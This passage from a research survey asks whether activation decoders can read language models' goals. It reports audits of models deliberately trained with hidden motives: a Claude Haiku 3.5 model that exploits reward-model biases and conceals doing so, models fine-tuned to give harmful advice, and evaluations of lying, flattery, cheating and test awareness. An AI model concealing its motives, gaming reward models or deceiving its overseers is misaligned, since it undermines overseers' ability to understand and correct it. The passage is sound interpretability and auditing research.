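Researchers also need to know which of a decoder's answers to trust, and asking the decoder how confident it is doesn't help. Torrielli and colleagues had their decoders rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The decoder for Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

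Repeated sampling works better. The researcher asks the same question several times with some randomness and uses the share of samples that agree as the measure of confidence. In the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues took ten samples per question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but left answers to only 19.4% of the questions.

An oracle is calibrated if answers with 80% agreement among its samples are right about 80% of the time. With 20 samples at the default temperature, the average gap between agreement and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points on Qwen3-8B to 18 on Gemma-2-9B. Torrielli and colleagues found that answers for five known secret words were enough to choose a better temperature for each oracle.

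Agreement between samples helps against hallucination but not necessarily against text inversion. In Taboo, copying a word from the text always gives a wrong answer, and these wrong answers usually had lower agreement than correct ones. On the running prompt, however, a decoder that adds 3 and 4 could answer 7 in all 20 samples. Its confidence would be well calibrated on ordinary prompts but badly miscalibrated on edited ones, so the researcher should measure calibration on both.

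Calibration may not carry over to new questions either. Torrielli and colleagues adjusted the Qwen3-8B oracle's answer probabilities using half their data and tested them on the rest. The average calibration gap was about 2 percentage points when both halves contained the same secret words, but about 13 when the test half contained only new words.

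## Whether such decoders can read open-ended goals

Every test so far has relied on a program that computes the value of b. People who build activation decoders mostly want answers that no program can supply, such as what a model is trying to achieve. To give those answers, a decoder trained on task variables would have to transfer what it learned from sums and boxes to something for which it never had a label.

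### How a goal differs from a task variable

Here, a goal is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, such as the user approving of the answer.

| | b in the running prompt | A goal |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | The 17 sums from 2 to 18 | No fixed list |
| Where a label could come from | A program computes it from the input | It depends on what the model learned in training |
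| Across prompts | Changes with the numbers | Often stays the same |
| After a successful swap | The answer changes from 14 to 16 | Behaviour changes in some situations, in ways that nobody can predict exactly |

The goal in the last row is the hardest to verify. If a researcher could replace "get the user's approval" with "be accurate" inside a model, the model should answer differently when the user is wrong. But the two goals recommend the same answer on most prompts, and where they differ, no program can compute the wording of the new answer. Interchange intervention accuracy requires a predicted output for each swap, so a researcher can't verify a goal in the way they verified b.

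A goal that never changes is also a poor thing to train on, because a decoder may learn to ignore it, as seems to have happened with the secret words in Taboo.

### Why the training reward can't be the label

Many models learn from a reward that a program computes, but the rewarded outcome can be the wrong label for a model's goal. In a 2022 maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still tended to go to the top right corner.

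A label program that recorded "reach the cheese" for every activation would have correctly described what was rewarded, but the agent's goal was to reach the corner. More training mazes of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because both goals led to the same square. A researcher can distinguish the two goals by moving the cheese, but only after thinking of the corner as a possible goal. The possible goals of a language model are much harder to list.

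### Two decoders that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine. The predictor couldn't predict this footage without representing the tampering in some form.

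The proposed remedy is a reporter, which is an activation decoder trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. People can label only the simple cases, where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get every simple case right:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, the predictor might store what is at each point in space, and the translator would look up which point holds the diamond.
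- The human simulator takes only the footage and the plan, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

Since both reporters give the same answers in training, they have the same loss. They disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also note that labelling errors favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the errors.

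In arithmetic, the same two decoders would be one that reads b and one that adds the operands, and editing b distinguishes them. This test doesn't work for open-ended goals because nobody knows what the right answer would be after an edit.

Checking that the decoder's answer changes when the activation does isn't enough, because the answer can change without reporting what the activation represents. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for being sensitive to the predictor's state, and gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit the footage. Such a decoder would rarely answer 8 on the edited activation, but it could pass on a goal, where the researcher can check only that the answer changed.

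Goals may be even harder to decode than the facts Christiano and colleagues considered. They chose questions about plain facts in the outside world, such as where the diamond is, and set aside questions about what the AI is "trying" to do.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Mallen and colleagues (2023) built an experimental version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt.

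A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would fail this test, because the model's answers for Bob are wrong. The probes still recovered the true answers to a significant extent. Training on easy questions alone made them only slightly worse on hard ones. Even the probes trained on Bob's labels didn't follow the model's output when they generalized. Mallen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent the correct answer in the same way whichever name is in the prompt.

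This is the most encouraging result for a decoder that learns from easy cases. But the probe always reads the same variable, whether an answer is correct, and only the difficulty changes. The researchers also knew the answers to the hard questions, so they could tell that the probe was working. A decoder trained on sums and then used on goals has to read a new variable, and nobody has the correct answers to check it against.

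### From new values to new tasks

The earlier evidence on smaller steps suggests that transfer weakens quickly. Kudo and colleagues' probes worked well on new sums, but Feng and colleagues' probes did much worse on stories and translations than on templates. The training that Tang, Kim and colleagues tried didn't carry over to new neurons or layers.

Oracles with broader training can handle some new tasks. Karvonen and colleagues held seven classification datasets out of training, including ones on news topics and on the language of a text. Untrained copies of the models scored close to chance on these datasets, while the trained oracles did clearly better. But the answers describe the input text, so text inversion would be enough to answer many of the questions.

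### Plans in game-playing agents

A plan resembles a goal more than a sum does, because it concerns something the model hasn't done yet. Plans are easier to study in games, where the rules limit which plans are possible.

Jenner and colleagues looked for plans in the chess network Leela. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker version couldn't. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe predicted the player's move after next with 92% accuracy.

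The intervention results are consistent with this. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activation on the square where that later move would land with one from a slightly different board. At layer 10, this lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55. The later move therefore passes tests much like those for b.

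The decoder could pass because the puzzle database lists the best line, which makes the plan a task variable. Jenner and colleagues had to leave out the puzzles that Leela got wrong, because there were many wrong lines and they couldn't tell which one Leela might be considering. A model with an unknown goal presents a similar problem, because there are many possible goals and researchers can't tell which one the model has.

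Labels can also come from what the agent does next. In 2025, Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto target squares. For each square of the board, they trained linear probes to predict how the agent would later step onto it and which way it would push a box off it. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations could make it carry out a different plan. Unlike a list of best moves, these labels describe the agent's real plan even if the plan is bad. But they still don't give its goal, since an agent could push a box along the same route to reach a target or to clear a corridor.

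Plans that a model considers and rejects leave even less to label. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tried to decode the path that a language model did not choose in small worlds described in text. The first probe got both members of a pair right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. A follow-up used pairs of worlds in which the choice and the candidate paths stayed the same but the correct answer switched, so a decoder with only that information couldn't beat 50%. The probe scored 52.1%, which was not significantly better than 50%.

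Sion points out that these failures don't show that the model never represented the other path. The experiments also revealed a leak that applies to goals. If there are only two candidates, a decoder that recognises the chosen one can name the other by elimination.

### Goals given in a prompt

Researchers can be sure of at least one part of a model's goals, the instructions they gave it. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to list all the instructions in a prompt, using only the activations from the last 128 tokens of the response. The score, which has a maximum of 1, rewards each instruction recovered and penalises invented ones. PRISM averaged 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier decoder.

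The labels record which instructions the prompt contained, not which ones influenced the response. Gressel and colleagues call their work a first step towards identifying the instructions that influence it. Some instructions will also be obvious from the response. If the model has written a polite email, a reader can guess without the activations that the prompt asked for politeness.

### Secrets and habits trained into a model

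A goal that comes from fine-tuning doesn't appear in the prompt at all. Researchers test decoders on such goals by training them into a model on purpose, so that they know roughly what the decoder ought to find. Karvonen and colleagues ran several tests of this general kind:

| What the oracle has to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using the model's internals |
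| Hidden instruction that the prompt gives in code | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using the model's internals |
| Facts about invented people, three open models | about 14% | about 5% without oracle training |
| Facts about invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | No clear difference between training mixes |
| What harmful fine-tuning changed | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for an earlier method |

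In two of three secret-keeping tests (the first two rows and a third on the user's gender), the oracle matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text. That method simply had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

The last row comes closest to a test for goals. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice, or encourage dangerous sports. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. An auditing agent, a language model that runs an investigation, then used the oracle's answer to guess what had changed.

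A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky finance. To score higher, it had to notice that something was wrong with the model. Neither method averaged more than 2, but most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so there may have been nothing more to find.

### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried something more like a real audit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used a natural language autoencoder, which pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, as in the competition mathematics study. Its main training needs no labels.

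The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. It first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study claimed that all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. The Haiku model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use various tools. It won if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

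In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a verbalizer passage describing this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder mainly helped the auditor connect odd habits with reward-model bias, and hardly helped it find more habits. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while the output of those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual biases.

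This is the best published evidence that a decoder can help identify something like a goal. One reason for caution is that the grading rules accepted the verbalizer's passages as evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to credit findings from the model's internals, so the win rate partly measures how often the verbalizer uses the right phrase.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under audit. Its training as an autoencoder didn't include the Oxford documents, but the weights it started from had already been trained on them. When it received an activation about chocolate in a recipe, it could have drawn the connection to reward models from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as bringing out the target model's latent knowledge, which may be right. But knowledge stored in a model's weights isn't necessarily present in the activation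 that the verbalizer received.

One useful control would be to train a verbalizer starting from the original Haiku. Another would be to give the existing verbalizer activations from the original Haiku as it processes the same recipe. If the verbalizer still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer itself.

The model's motive is also unclear. Training rewarded 47 habits, which the model could have learned separately or as consequences of a single aim, pleasing reward models. The five preferences left out of the second stage help distinguish these explanations, since a model that had learned 47 separate habits would have little reason to show the other five.

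### Checking an answer that has no label

Even without a label for the model's state, researchers can change the situation in a way that should change that state, and check whether the decoder's answer changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the belief that a safety test is under way. The verbalizer mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, less often when the prompts were more realistic, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested.

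In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that these changes would also affect other states. A model that represented how artificial a prompt looked, but had no belief about being tested, would produce the same pattern.

One of the autoencoder experiments came closer to swapping a goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number, and the verbalizer's passages mentioned the reward. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in those passages, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a change in a random direction.

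This test had a definite predicted outcome, and the model behaved as predicted, although the behaviour was fragile and didn't reproduce on the public version. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but argue that the state could have been a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a leaning towards even numbers, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

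A model's behaviour can also supply labels. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" role trained within Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about what the model has done or would do. A judge model checks these answers against samples of the model's real behaviour. On tests for lying, flattery and cheating, the observer averaged an AUC of 0.907. A stronger model that read only the transcript scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796.

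So on these tests the oracle did worse than a good reader of the text. The observer's advantage seems to depend on sharing the model's weights, because two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But a label based on behaviour can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every sample, as with the cheese and the corner.

### More varied training or topic words

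These results could mean that decoders learn a general skill that improves with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues favour this view, and their oracles usually did best with the full training mix.

The gains were uneven, though. On the secret-keeping tests, an oracle trained only on LatentQA data already did about as well as the best earlier methods that used the model's internals, but it was more sensitive to training settings. On the user-gender test, it scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the choice of training mix made no clear difference to scores on the test about invented people.

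Decoders may instead pick up topic words from the activation and add a plausible story. Šekrst and Geld argue that an autoencoder's training wouldn't prevent this. Suppose a verbalizer writes, "A recipe with chocolate. The model is trying to please a reward model." The reconstructor may need only the first sentence to rebuild the activation, in which case the reward doesn't depend on whether the second is true. If the second sentence does help the reconstruction, that could be because the words "reward model" move the vector in a useful direction, whether or not the model has that motive.

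Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own checks fit this argument. Deleting true claims from the passages hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on a related subject helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. The verbalizer was right about themes more often than about details, and its rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These checks covered only claims about the input text, so they don't show how accurate the verbalizer's claims about motives are.

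The argument applies most directly to autoencoders. An oracle trains on questions with labelled answers, so a false answer does cost it something in training. The successes also need different explanations:

| Success | Could a topic word explain it? | Could the decoder's own knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word in Taboo | Yes, the answer is a single word | No, the oracle never trained on the secret |
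| Subject of harmful fine-tuning | Yes | Unlikely, since the prompt gave no clue |
| Facts about invented people | Partly, if the name brings up the right food or sport | No, the facts were invented |
| Motive in the Haiku audit | Only partly, since the win required a link to reward models | Yes, the verbalizer started from the audited model |

The oracles do seem to read something from the activations that the text doesn't contain, but they could have produced the results in the table by reading which subjects are active in a model, without reading the model's goal. The difference matters for safety because "help the user avoid risky investments" and "push the user into risky investments" are opposite goals with the same topic. Dawlah and colleagues' probes had a related difficulty, since they could hardly recover who did what to whom from the part of the activations that translates most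 easily into words.

A question can also suggest the explanation that the decoder gives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording the question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests a motive that "Why did the assistant answer with this?" does not.

### An experiment on transfer from task variables to goals

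None of these studies tested whether training on computed variables helps a decoder read goals. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles learned from nearby text, existing classification datasets and system prompts, while PRISM learned from prompts. The autoencoders had no labels for what the target model was computing. The probes for chess and Sokoban were trained directly on the plans they had to predict.

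A suitable experiment needs goals that a program can label but that neither the text nor the decoder's memory gives away. One way is to teach a model a set of codes:

1. **Generate the goals.** Ten objects, ten boxes and two directions ("get hats into Box 1" or "keep hats out of Box 1") give 200 goals. Each goal gets two codes, such as K7 and R4.
2. **Teach the codes through choices.** The researcher fine-tunes a model on prompts such as `Player K7. Box 1 is empty. Box 2 holds a hat. A: move the hat to Box 1. B: leave it.` and rewards the choice that suits the goal. The training data never describe a goal in words.
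3. **Check what the model learned.** New prompts separate each intended goal from its rivals, such as "always move something" or "get hats into any box". The researcher drops the codes that fail.
4. **Verify the site.** The researcher takes activations from before the options appear, so that they can't contain the choice. Swapping them between two codes should make the model choose as the other player would. On prompts where the two goals recommend different options, a swap with no effect scores 0% and one that makes the model choose at random scores 50%.
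5. **Separate the goal from the code.** A probe trains on one code for each goal and is tested on the other. If it fails, the site may hold only the code, and the researcher should try a later layer or position.
6. **Train the decoders.** The first three oracles are the ones proposed earlier for testing verification: a broad mix alone (first), and the same mix with some questions about verified (second) or unverified (third) task variables. A fourth gets questions about half of the coded goals instead.
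7. **Test them on the other half.** Each oracle ranks descriptions of the possible goals, and the researcher scores whether the right one comes first.

The first three oracles train only on activations from the original model, so their training data contains no information about what K7 means. Text inversion would recover the code but not the goal. If every prompt mentions four objects and four boxes, including those in the goal, a text-only baseline has 32 candidates and scores about 3%.

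The opposite pairs test whether a decoder can read the goal or only its topic. A decoder that identifies "hats" and "Box 1" but can't tell which way the player wants the hats to go will get the direction right half the time. The number of goals matters more than the number of prompts, because a decoder may give the same answer for every prompt with the same goal. With 100 goals, the 95% confidence interval around 50% could extend as far as 10 points on either side, so a result of 55% would be weak evidence that the decoder does better than chance.

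| Which oracles get the direction right clearly more than half the time | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| None | This kind of oracle can't read direction here, so the test says nothing about transfer |
| Only the fourth | Reading goals takes training on goals |
| The second and fourth | Verified task variables help |
| The second, third and fourth | Questions about computed variables help, whether or not anyone verifies them |
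| All four | Broad training is enough |

If the second oracle does well, the next test should use goals that the program can't generate. The researcher could fine-tune separate models for goals such as prolonging conversations or winning praise from the user, and test each in situations where its intended goal and rival goals would lead to different behavior. The researcher would also train a matching set of models on text about the same subjects, without rewarding them for pursuing any goal. If the oracle reports a desire for praise in a model that was only trained on text about praise, it is still detecting the topic rather than a goal.
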